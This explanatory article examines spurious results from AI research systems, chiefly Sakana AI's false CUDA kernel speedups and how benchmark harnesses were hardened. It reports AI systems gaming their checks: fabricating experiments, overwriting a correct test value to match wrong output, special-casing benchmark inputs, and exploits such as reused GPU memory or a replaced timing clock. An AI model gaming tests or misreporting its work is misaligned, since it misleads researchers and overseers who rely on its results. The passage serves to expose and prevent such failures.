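# False breakthroughs announced by AI research systems, and why their own checks missed them

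## How AI research systems check their own results

AI systems now propose research ideas, write and run code, analyse the output, write papers and prove theorems. Most also test their results before anyone announces them, but some results that passed those tests were false. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) announced that a system at the Tokyo company Sakana AI had made one matrix operation about 150 times faster, but the new program was slower than the one it replaced. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system whose papers reported supporting experiments it had never run, although its developers had told it not to do this.

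A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) sets the threshold at one stage of research in which the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action. Many agents go much further. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) reports that a system called FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, without human intervention and at an average cost of $1,040 each. Nobody reads the code and logs behind papers produced at that rate, so readers depend heavily on built-in checks, which are the tests a result must pass within the system or its developer's pipeline before anyone announces it.

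### From idea to announcement

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several academic groups, checks its work at the stages where AI research systems usually do. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage. The system works on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. It starts with a list of ideas, searches a database of scientific papers for each one, and discards any that are too similar to existing work.

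Next it writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, the system records the error message and marks the attempt as buggy, and it may return later to repair it. If the code finishes, one model critiques the code and another, which can interpret images, checks the plots for unclear labels, missing legends and misleading displays. The system labels an attempt "non-buggy" if it runs to the end and the image model finds no problems with its plots, but such an attempt can still measure the wrong thing. The work moves from a prototype through tuning to the main experiments and then to ablations, which remove or alter one component to find out what it contributes. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next.

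The system then writes the paper from its notes and plots. An automated reviewer, a language model that scores a finished paper or submission, produces five separate reviews and then makes a final decision in the role of a conference's area chair.

People also did some of the checking, at least in the system's best-known trial. Lu and colleagues picked the most promising output by hand at every stage and sent three of the finished papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. One of their criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, which suggests that they did not leave that to the automated checks. Human reviewers scored one paper above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as it had planned from the start.

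Newer systems check more often. ScientistTwo, built at Google (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *ScientistTwo*, 2026), follows most stages with a critic, a model that accepts the work, rejects it or sends it back for another round. The critics check whether an idea is new, whether it beats the existing method on part of a benchmark and then on all of it, whether the ablations clearly show what each part contributes, and whether the review score is high enough. The two steps without a critic are the first draft of the paper and the system's own reproduction of the baseline, the existing method that the new idea has to beat. A poor reproduction makes weak ideas look good, at least until the later comparison with the published score.

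### Three kinds of built-in check

What a check can catch depends mostly on who made it and on what material it works from.

A harness is the surrounding code that developers write to run an AI system's output and score it. When the output is a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), the harness runs it and a trusted reference program on the same inputs, compares their outputs and times both. The speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's. Because the harness executes the actual program, fluent writing cannot affect the score. But it covers only what its developers thought to test, and a mistake in it affects every candidate it scores.

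*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, documents a flaw in the test harness of KernelBench, a popular benchmark. The harness ran the reference program first, and the new kernel then reused the memory that still held the reference's correct output. A kernel that computed only part of the result could therefore pass the correctness test. The developers fixed this by running the new kernel first. Such flaws persisted with better models. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), early runs showed speedups above 1,000-fold because a different harness reused its inputs, which allowed kernels to save time by caching.

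Self-verification is a check that the agent itself designs or carries out on its own work. It can reach places where no developer has written a harness, which matters in open research, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Its weakness is that the misunderstanding behind an error tends to shape the test too. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives unusually clear examples from finite element analysis, a method for simulating how structures and materials respond to loads. The agents wrote solvers and tested them, and the study then ran its own benchmark checks:

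- The model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading in its code and in its expected test values. Its tests passed, and four of the five benchmark checks failed.
- GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was supposed to verify, so a solver that always returned zero would have passed. The solver it submitted failed all six benchmark checks.
- In another task Kimi K3 had the correct expected stress in its test, and replaced it with a calculation that matched its own wrong output.

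An agent's own tests can also fail to detect that planned work is missing. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to real scientific papers. One agent built its completeness checker from the list of runs it had scheduled instead of its original plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs were missing. The researchers inspected 64 submissions by hand and found lenient self-verification in 58.

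An automated reviewer has the widest scope of the three checks. It can object to a weak argument, a missing comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, none of which a harness can score. But it usually receives only the paper, where an invented table looks just like a real one. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* compared the system's papers with the code and result files behind them. For one of the three research problems, it chose a paper with a review score of 6 over papers with 6.25 and 6.5 because it found more false numbers and claims in the higher-scoring ones.

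A language model is better at finding methodological flaws in AI-generated research when it sees the code and execution logs (machine-written records of each run and its output) as well as the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested this on the output of research agents. Given only the paper, the model classified 51% of cases correctly, about the same as chance. Given the code and logs too, it classified 74% correctly, which is still far from reliable.

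A reviewer's score is also weaker evidence once the system has used that reviewer's feedback to revise its paper. ScientistTwo revises its drafts with feedback from an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer, and Nam and colleagues also report scores from a second automated reviewer that played no part in the revision. Across 49 papers, the first round of feedback raised the acceptance rate from 47% to 80% with ScholarPeer and from 49% to 73% with the independent reviewer. After the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the independent reviewer accepted two fewer. The first round seems to have improved the papers, but the second probably did more to fit them to ScholarPeer than to improve the research.

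An audit, by contrast, is an examination of a result by people or tools outside the system that produced it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses the word more loosely, describing "audit agents" inside a research system that scientists used to reproduce results, prevent leakage of test data and detect forbidden downloads. These agents have logs that a reviewer with only the paper lacks, but they are part of the system and rely on records it keeps, so they count as built-in checks. Outsiders often have less information. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

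### Five faults behind a spurious breakthrough

A spurious breakthrough is a result that passes the system's built-in checks and is announced as an advance, but is false, misdescribed or less than claimed. Five faults can produce such a result, and a check that catches one fault may not catch any of the others.

Sometimes an experiment runs and produces a number that does not measure what it should. Jr. AI Scientist produced a subtle case while working on a method for telling images of known classes from images of unknown ones. By convention, test code in that field processes images in batches, each containing only known or only unknown classes. The agent's code normalised the scores within each batch, so the make-up of the batch distorted them and the method appeared to improve. The developers write that a human expert would spot this at once, but the agent often arrived at such solutions.

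In other cases the system did not run the experiment as its paper describes. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the sources, code or experiments behind it "claim drift". Rerunning the code does not expose this. Nam and colleagues examined 50 ScientistTwo papers and could reproduce the reported scores in all 50, but the method in the paper matched the code in only 39. In a later version, with an added agent to repair such mismatches, the two matched in 49 of 49 papers. The extreme form is fabrication, in which the system reports a number it never produced or an experiment it never ran.

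Fabrication is easy to confuse with misattribution, where the number is real but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers from Lee and colleagues' benchmark. Among the claims without proper support, about four in five of the numbers existed in the agent's files, so a search for invented figures would miss most of these errors.

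A result can also be accurate and still mislead because the system picked it after seeing the scores. If an agent tries enough variants, one of them will score well by luck, and if the paper reports only that one, readers can't tell how many others did worse. Luo and colleagues found that two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, chose which experiments to report using an internal score that included performance on the test data. Both systems favoured strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak.

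The last fault is a claim that differs from what the work proved or that isn't new. The difference between claim and proof is clearest in mathematics. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The computer establishes that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, but a person still has to judge whether those definitions capture the problem named in the announcement. Novelty checks are limited too, because a literature search finds only papers that are in the database and match the query. The developers of Jr. AI Scientist call their novelty check fragile and incomplete, and Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the systems in their survey report any novelty check.

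### False passes and false alarms

A false pass is a wrong result that a check accepts. A false alarm is a sound result that it rejects.

| | The check accepts | The check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is sound** | Correct pass | False alarm |
| **The result is wrong** | False pass | Correct rejection |

Only checks that pass bad work lead to false breakthroughs, but checks that reject good work also do harm, because nobody will look for the work they rejected. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write checking programs, found checkers that imposed conditions the task never set, such as a limit on which files a software fix may change. For eight of the 16 faulty checkers it analysed, the agent's self-tests used only solutions that already met the extra condition, so the tests passed even though the checker would reject a correct solution that didn't meet it, such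 as a fix in another file.

A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a check tends to make. Lu and colleagues compared their automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on papers from 2025. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. For human reviewers in a consistency experiment at NeurIPS 2021, the same two rates were 17% and 52%. Averaging the accuracy rates for accepted and rejected papers gives 66% for both the automated and human reviewers, which is the basis for the claim that the automated reviewer performs on par with people. But the automated reviewer was more likely to accept rejected papers, which is the worse error for someone deciding whether to believe a result. The comparison is limited because the two sets of papers differ and a conference's decision is a judgement of merit, not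 a finding that the results are true.

### Reward hacking and responsibility

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task, whether or not the system meant to cheat. In a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, likewise judges a measurement's validity by whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent. For example, the KernelBench flaw gave full marks to a kernel that left half its output uncomputed. That score was worthless whether the model had exploited the reused memory or simply written a bug.

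An AI research system's own checks can miss an error for different reasons. Kimi K3 itself was at fault when it overwrote a correct expected value to match its wrong answer. In KernelBench, the fault was in the developers' harness, which gave kernels access to the reference program's output, and a better model would not have fixed it. People can also be at fault, by announcing a result based on a check that could not have caught the error.

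These failures can also occur together. Sakana AI said in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company had published the speedups after testing them only in-house. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* reports even larger false speedups, of 1,000-fold. It traces them to the harness, describes adding rules against caching and similar shortcuts to every agent's instructions, and presents the episode as a warning.

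## The AI CUDA Engineer's false speedups

Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025, and within a day people outside the company had shown that one of the system's best results was false. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and few engineers can write fast kernels in it. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which the AI evaluation group METR published six days before the launch, gave a rough estimate that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Lange and colleagues estimated that each of their system's kernels cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours to produce.

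### How the system wrote and tested kernels

The system worked through the 250 tasks of KernelBench: 100 basic operations, 100 short combinations of operations and 50 neural network architectures. Each task is a piece of code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the goal is to write a CUDA kernel that produces the same output faster. Lange and colleagues divide the work into four stages.

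In the first stage, a language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes all its parameters as arguments. The system runs both versions on random inputs and compares the results. In the second stage, a model translates the function into a CUDA kernel. The system compiles the kernel, runs it and compares its output with PyTorch's, allowing small numerical differences. If the kernel fails, a model summarises the error and the system tries again with the summary in the prompt. More than 91% of the tasks passed this stage.

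The third stage tries to make the kernels faster. A group of models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o) proposes four kernels in each of ten rounds, for a total of 40 per task. The system again compares each kernel's output with the reference, and times the kernel on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It discards the kernels that fail and includes up to five of the others in the next prompt, ordered from slowest to fastest to help the models identify what made the later ones faster. The fourth stage stores working kernels in an archive and retrieves those written for similar tasks as examples.

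This design lets a false pass spread. If the comparison wrongly accepts a kernel with a very fast time, the system puts that kernel last in the next prompt, as the best example so far. The kernel can also reach the prompts for other tasks through the archive. Later stages don't correct the mistake because they rely on the same comparison.

### What Sakana AI claimed

In its launch post, which The Current reproduced with a time stamp of 1:28 a.m. on 20 February, the company promised speedups of 10 to 100x over common machine-learning operations. The median speedups in the paper were far lower, at 1.34x over ordinary PyTorch across all 250 tasks and 1.52x across the 186 where the system's kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The system's kernels at least matched torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, on 149 tasks. The highlighted results in the version of the paper now online include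 only four tasks with a speedup above 10x over ordinary PyTorch.

Lange and colleagues reported their most striking speedups on the project page: 381x for instance normalisation, a standard step in image networks, and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

Some very large speedups on this benchmark are plausible. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales each row of the other matrix, so a program that treats the diagonal matrix as a full n by n matrix does about n times as much arithmetic as necessary. Lange and colleagues report a 57x speedup for this task, and the kernel from the original KernelBench study had already reached 13x. METR had warned that KernelBench's reference programs are naive PyTorch rather than highly optimised code, which makes them easy to beat.

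The same kind of reasoning makes 147x for triangular matrices very hard to believe. Multiplying two full n by n matrices takes n³ multiplications. If both are lower triangular and the program skips every zero, it needs n(n+1)(n+2)/6, or about a sixth as many. The remaining factor of about 25 would have to come from doing that arithmetic faster than Nvidia's own tuned library. Lange and colleagues write that they found matrix multiplication hard to improve because PyTorch often uses highly optimised implementations. METR's fastest result on any problem, after up to 300 attempts at each, was 30x.

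Sakana also released an archive of 30,615 kernels and labelled 17,481 of them correct. The paper calls these kernels "verified" and suggests using them to train other models, but "verified" meant only that a kernel had passed the system's own tests. Outsiders later audited the archive. The count of correct kernels also seems to contain an error. For the 50 network architectures, the paper lists 3,271 correct kernels and 2,249 incorrect ones, but its two categories of error for the same group add up to 3,271. The two figures are probably swapped, which would reduce the number labelled correct to 16,459.

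### How an unfinished kernel passed

When a PyTorch program finishes with a block of GPU memory, PyTorch keeps the block for reuse without erasing it. The next program that requests a block of the same size may receive it with the old contents still inside. Skipping the erasure saves time and is normally harmless, because a correct program overwrites the whole block with its own output.

Sakana's test ran the reference program first, so the old contents could be the correct answer.

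| Step | What happens | What memory block X holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference program computes the answer | The correct answer |
| 2 | PyTorch marks block X as free, while the harness keeps another copy of the answer | The correct answer, still intact |
| 3 | The new kernel asks for space for its output and receives block X | The correct answer |
| 4 | The new kernel finishes without filling the block | The correct answer wherever the kernel wrote nothing |
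| 5 | The harness compares block X with its own copy | The two match, and the kernel passes |

If the new kernel runs first, block X holds leftovers from some other calculation and the comparison fails.

A kernel can return the correct answer from leftover memory only if that answer is both in the copy that the harness uses for the comparison and in memory that PyTorch considers free. This can easily happen with triangular multiplication, because the product of two lower triangular matrices is also lower triangular. Suppose the reference program multiplies the matrices, writes a version with the upper half cleared into a new block, and discards the first product. The discarded block already holds the correct answer. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects publicly reported ways to cheat KernelBench and links Sakana's triangular kernel to one of them,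 in which a kernel returns an "empty" output and gets back memory that the reference has just released.

The fault can let a kernel pass when it does too little, such as writing nothing to the block, but a kernel that fills the block with wrong numbers still fails. A kernel that writes nothing also has less work to do, so a search for speed will tend to favour it.

KernelBench generates its inputs at random, which guards against a kernel that has memorised one answer. But the unfinished kernel can pass however many inputs are tested, because the reference program computes the correct answer for each one and leaves it in memory.

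Like Sakana's test harness, KernelBench's own ran the reference first. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2025) still listed this order as a problem with the benchmark. Lange and colleagues say they used KernelBench's tasks unchanged, but do not say whether they also used its test code.

### How outsiders found it

An X user called main_horse retimed one of the kernels that Sakana had listed with a speedup of about 150x and found that it ran about three times slower than PyTorch. When the user ran the kernel before the reference program instead of after it, the kernel failed the correctness test. This failure supports the memory explanation over most others, because a kernel that computes its own result would give the same answer in either order.

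The memory fault explains how the kernel passed the correctness test, but not the whole timing gap. The same kernel was measured as both 150x faster and three times slower, a difference of a factor of about 450. Sakana later mentioned repairs to the "runtime profiling harness" as well as the evaluation code, which suggests that the timing had its own problems. The company has not explained what they were.

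Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the kernel's code to o3-mini-high, the company's small reasoning model set to high effort, and reported that it found the bug in seconds. Beyer also noticed that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results. Two timings of the same program on the same hardware should roughly agree, so even someone who cannot read CUDA could have suspected an error.

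Sakana's system already included a model that could find this bug, since o3-mini was one of the four models that proposed kernels in its third stage. But the paper describes no step in which a model reviewed the code of a kernel that had already passed. Beyer's question was also easier, because it concerned a single kernel that already looked suspicious. Sakana had tens of thousands of kernels, and its tests gave it no reason to single out any of them except for the size of its speedup.

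Tri Dao, the researcher behind the FlashAttention kernels, reportedly objected that some of the results were about 30 times above the theoretical maximum. Checking a speedup against the hardware's limits requires expertise but not access to the code.

The other checks depended on what Sakana AI had published. Its website gave each kernel a page, and the page for multiplying tall, narrow matrices shows the PyTorch reference program, the input sizes, and a ranking of kernels by running time and speedup. With the kernel's code, anyone with a suitable GPU could repeat the test and change the order of its steps. If the company had released only the paper, outsiders could still have called the 147x speedup implausible, but it would have been much harder to show why the kernel passed.

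### What Sakana AI conceded

Sakana acknowledged the fault in a post on X. A copy on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a Japanese page that collects reactions to the launch, is dated 22 February, and the technology press had reported the statement by 24 February. The company said that, besides the memory exploit, the system could find "other novel exploits" in the benchmark's tasks. It thanked main_horse, said it had closed many of the loopholes, promised a revised paper and ended: "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

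The paper describes a narrower problem than Sakana's statement does. The PDF on the company's site is still dated 20 February, but it includes thanks to main_horse for finding the fault, so the company must have changed it after the launch. According to the statement, the exploit worked "in a number of cases". The paper puts this at "a small percentage of cases", leaves the other exploits out of the passage, and describes the repaired harness as eliminating "such loopholes" rather than many of them. The two accounts are compatible, but neither gives a count. One per cent of the 17,481 kernels labelled correct would be about 175, and even a small share of the archive could include a large share of the fastest kernels.

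In the same section of the paper, Lange and colleagues write that they "sanity-check our top kernels" for accuracy over a range of inputs and for code that exploits the test or does something trivial. The PDF has changed since launch, so it doesn't show whether that sentence was in the original version. If it was, the check missed a kernel that Sakana had promoted as one of its two best results. Testing a range of inputs would not have exposed the bug if the reference still ran first, but reading the code should have, since o3-mini-high found the bug that way.

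The amended paper also reports different figures from the project page. The page still gives a speedup of 381x for instance normalisation, while the paper gives 4.13x. For lower triangular multiplication, the page gives 147x, but the paper's main results range from 0.65x to 0.77x, so the new kernel is slower than PyTorch. The accompanying text still lists triangular multiplication among the operations with strong speedups. A side experiment in the paper reports 4.41x for it in one setting, but 0.49x and 0.65x in the two others. A kernel that skips the zeros could in principle reach 4.41x, since the savings in arithmetic alone would allow a speedup of up to about 6x, but a single high score on this task needs a separate check.

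The summary figures barely reflect these corrections, if at all. The project page and the amended paper both give 186 successful tasks and medians of 1.52x and 1.34x. A task that falls from 147x to below 1x should no longer count as a success. Either Sakana did not recalculate the totals, or the 147x kernel came from a separate run that the totals never included; the two documents don't show which. The medians would hardly change in either case, because a median depends very little on the size of the largest values.

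One of the largest remaining speedups may be meaningless for a different reason. The amended paper reports 85x in one place and up to 129x in another for a task that performs a three-dimensional convolution, applies group normalisation and takes the mean. At its default settings, group normalisation shifts each group of values so that their average is zero. If the task then averages over all the groups, the correct answer is zero for every input. A kernel could therefore return zeros without computing the convolution, and its speedup would not show that it runs convolutions faster.

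METR had removed tasks like this from its version of KernelBench before Sakana's launch. It dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because KernelBench tolerates errors of up to 0.01 and a kernel that returns only zeros would pass. It also dropped tasks whose outputs hardly varied between sets of random inputs, and modified some others. In all, its filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks that Sakana used. Lange and colleagues cite METR's filtering and say that they kept the original tasks to allow a simple comparison with earlier results. That is a fair reason to include the tasks in an average, but it gives little support for presenting the largest speedups as discoveries.

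Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later said the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results pointed to gains closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia story. Those gains equal speedups of 1.1x to 2x, a range that includes both medians in the paper but none of the speedups promised in the launch post. The web address of the original announcement now leads to *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a revised project with a stricter benchmark.

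### A cheating model or a faulty test

Sakana said that its system had found a way to cheat, and many readers accepted this account. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, discussed the episode as reward hacking and quoted the sentence about a "memory exploit in the evaluation code". The newsletter credits those words to the user who examined the kernels, but they come from Sakana's statement. As a result, some readers saw the company's interpretation of the fault presented as an outsider's finding.

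Some evidence supports this view. The third-stage prompts included which kernels had passed and how fast they were, giving the models the information needed to pursue the score. Sakana later reported kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120x, and *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* also describes these kernels as "cheating". A model could use information about how PyTorch reuses memory to write such a kernel on purpose.

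The triangular kernel could have come from an ordinary mistake that left part of the output unwritten, without any plan by the model. The harness accepts such a kernel, it gets an excellent timing score, and the system keeps it and shows it to the models as an example. With 40 kernels for each of 250 tasks, the search had many chances to produce such a mistake. METR's agents had produced a result of the same kind, which METR simply called "spurious" and attributed to the program receiving memory that the correct solution had used.

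Critics at the time blamed the developers. Shane Gu, an AI researcher, complained on 21 February that Sakana had made a grand announcement without running even the most intuitive tests. Another commentator, posting as kyo_takano, defended the company, saying that the team had used matching outputs as a proxy for equivalent computations and that an unexpected behaviour of CUDA had let the previous result pass the check. kyo_takano considered the fault unintended and detectable only in hindsight. Scrapbox preserves both posts.

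The defence is right that the fault is subtle, and there is no sign that Sakana meant to deceive anyone. But the claim about hindsight is wrong, because METR had publicly described the mechanism six days before the launch, on a page that at least the amended version of Sakana's paper cites. METR's staff had inspected the solutions by hand, distrusted one because it was "way too fast" and removed it, all without a new harness.

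Sakana may have seen the problem before the launch. The original text of *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, printed below the statement of 24 February, mentions that the company had thrown out some early results because the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The article does not date that discovery. If Sakana made it during development, the company knew about this kind of false pass and still published one as a headline result. But the sentence may instead reflect a first response to the posts on X, in which case it is not evidence of what the team knew beforehand.

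The developers' error is therefore well established. The harness gave unfinished kernels access to the correct answer, changing the running order exposed this, and the company published an implausible speedup without catching the error. Whether any model intended to exploit the harness is unknown. The kernel's code is not enough to tell, because deliberate reuse of the old memory and an accidental failure to overwrite it can look the same. The models' written reasoning when they proposed the kernel might help, and so might the earlier kernels that led to it, if they showed a working program gradually doing less. The paper includes the models' explanations for three versions of an image network, but none for the triangular kernel.

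## Building a speed test that rejects false speedups

KernelBench originally tested each kernel on one input size, filled most inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1, and compared the kernel's running time with that of ordinary PyTorch. Each of these choices let false speedups through, and several groups published fixes in 2025 and 2026. A tester should check whether a kernel gives the right answers before timing it, because the running time of a kernel that skips work means little.

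### Fresh memory and running order

Sakana's triangular kernel showed why the new kernel should run before the reference. Running each kernel in a separate process is safer still, because it also clears away data and settings left by earlier kernels. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in its main tests. It also gives each kernel a private copy of the inputs, so the kernel can't change the numbers the reference will use.

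The test must also protect its clock. A kernel comes with ordinary Python code that runs inside the test program and can change how that program measures time. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes replacing the clock function with one that always returns zero, which makes any kernel look infinitely fast. In another attack, a model instructed to cheat slowed down the reference program, and the harness reported a speedup of 93,862x. To fix such flaws, one model attacked the test while another patched it after each success. This cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%, but the patches also blocked a standard PyTorch function for compiling kernels, which honest submissions use.

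### Inputs the search did not measure

Testing with more random seeds helps little if every seed produces the same kind of number. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a kernel by GPT-5.5 that exploited this. The kernel was supposed to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If the input had the shape used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, the kernel returned it unchanged. All the test values were positive, so the output was correct, and the measured speedup was 374x.

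For any other shape, the same code ran a proper ReLU kernel, so it would also have passed a test with several shapes but only positive values. Zhang and colleagues keep the shape fixed and multiply the input values by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative values expose the shortcut. Multiplying by 3 exposed a different fault in a normalisation kernel, which calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Its errors were below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but 0.236 on the larger ones. Across seven models, the changed values exposed at least one faulty kernel on 35 of KernelBench's 250 tasks.

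Changing the input shape tests whether a gain carries over to other sizes. Sakana's replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, checks each kernel on several input sizes, starting weights and seeds, and allows errors of only 0.00001. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, the September 2025 paper that introduced it, found that kernels for layer normalisation and for a small linear layer lost speed on sizes they had not been tuned for, while a kernel for a larger network block kept its gain. Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate to write a kernel for one known shape, and I think that is right for someone who always runs that shape. But the announcement then has to name the shape, because "faster layer normalisation" implies a gain on other shapes too.

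*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) is the source of the widely repeated figure that about 30% of AI kernel gains fail on new configurations. It used 22 tasks for Apple's GPUs, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 started from a working kernel and proposed one revision per round. The harness measured each revision on a few configurations and kept it if the score improved. After 10 to 15 rounds, it ran the highest-scoring kernel on a configuration that the search had never measured, such as a new size, a different cryptographic parameter or differently distributed data.

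In 53 cases, the winning kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured configurations. Sixteen of these winners failed to reach 1.05x on the new configuration. Ten were slower than the starting kernel, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong answers.

Gallego had not told the models to cheat. On one task, every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2, and Opus wrote a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". The kernel's speedup was 8.14x at degree 2, but at degree 3 it ran at 0.90x, a slowdown. Another kernel fell from 2.10x on the measured configuration to 0.34x on a new one. Its code contained no special case for the test, so a reviewer could easily have read it and seen nothing wrong. The kernel used a bulkier subroutine, which the compiler copied into three places for the measured configuration and fifteen for the new one. With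 fifteen copies, the program ran out of fast storage.

Two of the sixteen failures behind the 30% were harmless, because the new configuration already ran close to the hardware's limit and left no room for improvement. Four other kernels passed only because the task description had revealed the supposedly hidden configuration and the model had written a special branch for it. The 30% is therefore not a rate of cheating. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the search, one of those four results fell from 2.31x to 0.68x. Gallego ran the whole study on a single M1 Pro chip with one search per model and task, so the exact percentage may not hold elsewhere. Gallego advises choosing hidden settings that a model can't guess. Sizes such as 192 and 1,536 worked well because the models had written special cases for powers of two.

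### Tasks with trivial answers

If a task's correct answer is always the same, no choice of inputs can expose a kernel that skips the computation, so the only fix is to remove the task. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose answer is always zero, including the group normalisation task behind one of Sakana's largest remaining speedups. Another reduces each row to its largest value and then subtracts the row's average, which is now that same value. On such tasks, a kernel that only writes zeros can show a speedup of 30x to 200x.

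For its September 2025 paper, Sakana adopted filters like METR's for tiny or nearly constant outputs. It also flagged a task if the output was nearly uniform along some dimension, or if Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the reference program to be inefficient or do redundant work.

The paper lists 88 of the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels as compromised. Sakana's newer system averaged a 3.13x speedup on all 200 tasks, but 1.49x without the compromised ones.

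The paper prints two kernels that it describes as cheating. The faster one, at 124x, is for a task that runs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over its channels, adds a bias and applies softmax. Softmax divides the exponential of each number in a list by the sum of all the exponentials. After the averaging, the list has only one number, x, so softmax gives eˣ/eˣ, which is always 1. The kernel hard-codes that 1.0 and applies the task's two remaining steps to it. The source code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them.

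That kernel gives the correct output for every input and does save time. The speedup is false only as a claim about convolutions, because the kernel doesn't need to perform a convolution. The speedup is also useless, because nobody needs a network layer that ignores its input.

The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x therefore doesn't measure how much of the original gain was false. For about 60 of the 88 tasks, the only objection was the language model's opinion of the reference program. These tasks include ordinary sequences, such as a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU, where a kernel can legitimately save time by combining the steps. Zhang and colleagues removed only the three tasks with constant answers. The higher average was also sensitive to a few large speedups. If 3.13x is a plain mean that includes the two printed kernels, those two contribute 0.87 of it.

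### A fair baseline

The other printed kernel, with a measured speedup of 51x, multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix. Lange and colleagues had earlier reported 57x for the same operation. The kernel does the intended calculation, and the measurement may well be accurate, but the comparison is misleading because the reference program multiplies by all the zeros in the diagonal matrix. A fair test would time the kernel against the one line of PyTorch that scales the rows directly.

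The result is misleading as a discovery, and the printed code also has an error that testing only one input size can miss. The code handles columns in blocks of 128. If the matrix's width is not a multiple of 128, it writes zeros past the end of each row. These zeros can overwrite the start of the next row, so the output is wrong for some sizes.

A tester should time both ordinary PyTorch and torch.compile and use the faster as the baseline, because neither is always faster. On an H100, Sakana's kernel for layer normalisation ran 12.52x as fast as one and 0.18x as fast as the other. The paper's table gives the higher figure for ordinary PyTorch, but an appendix says that the layer normalisation results use torch.compile, so it is unclear which score belongs to which baseline. For a common loss function, the kernel ran 0.91x as fast as ordinary PyTorch and 24.87x as fast as torch.compile.

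Differences in numerical precision can also produce false speedups. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply 32-bit matrices in a faster but slightly less precise mode called TF32, which PyTorch users turn on with one setting. KernelBench leaves TF32 off for its reference, so a kernel can appear much faster just by turning it on. When Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the reference and varied the input values, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, and none of the seven models they tested matched PyTorch's speed on average.

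That result is weak evidence about systems that refine a kernel over many rounds, because each model made five independent attempts without feedback. The TF32 baseline is also unfair to a kernel that keeps full precision, because that kernel does more exact work than the baseline. The group's follow-up suggests that the measured speedup depends heavily on the choice of number format. In a 16-bit format, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63x speedup on combinations of operations. Those gains came mainly from combining steps, not from a forgotten setting in the baseline.

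### Repeated timing

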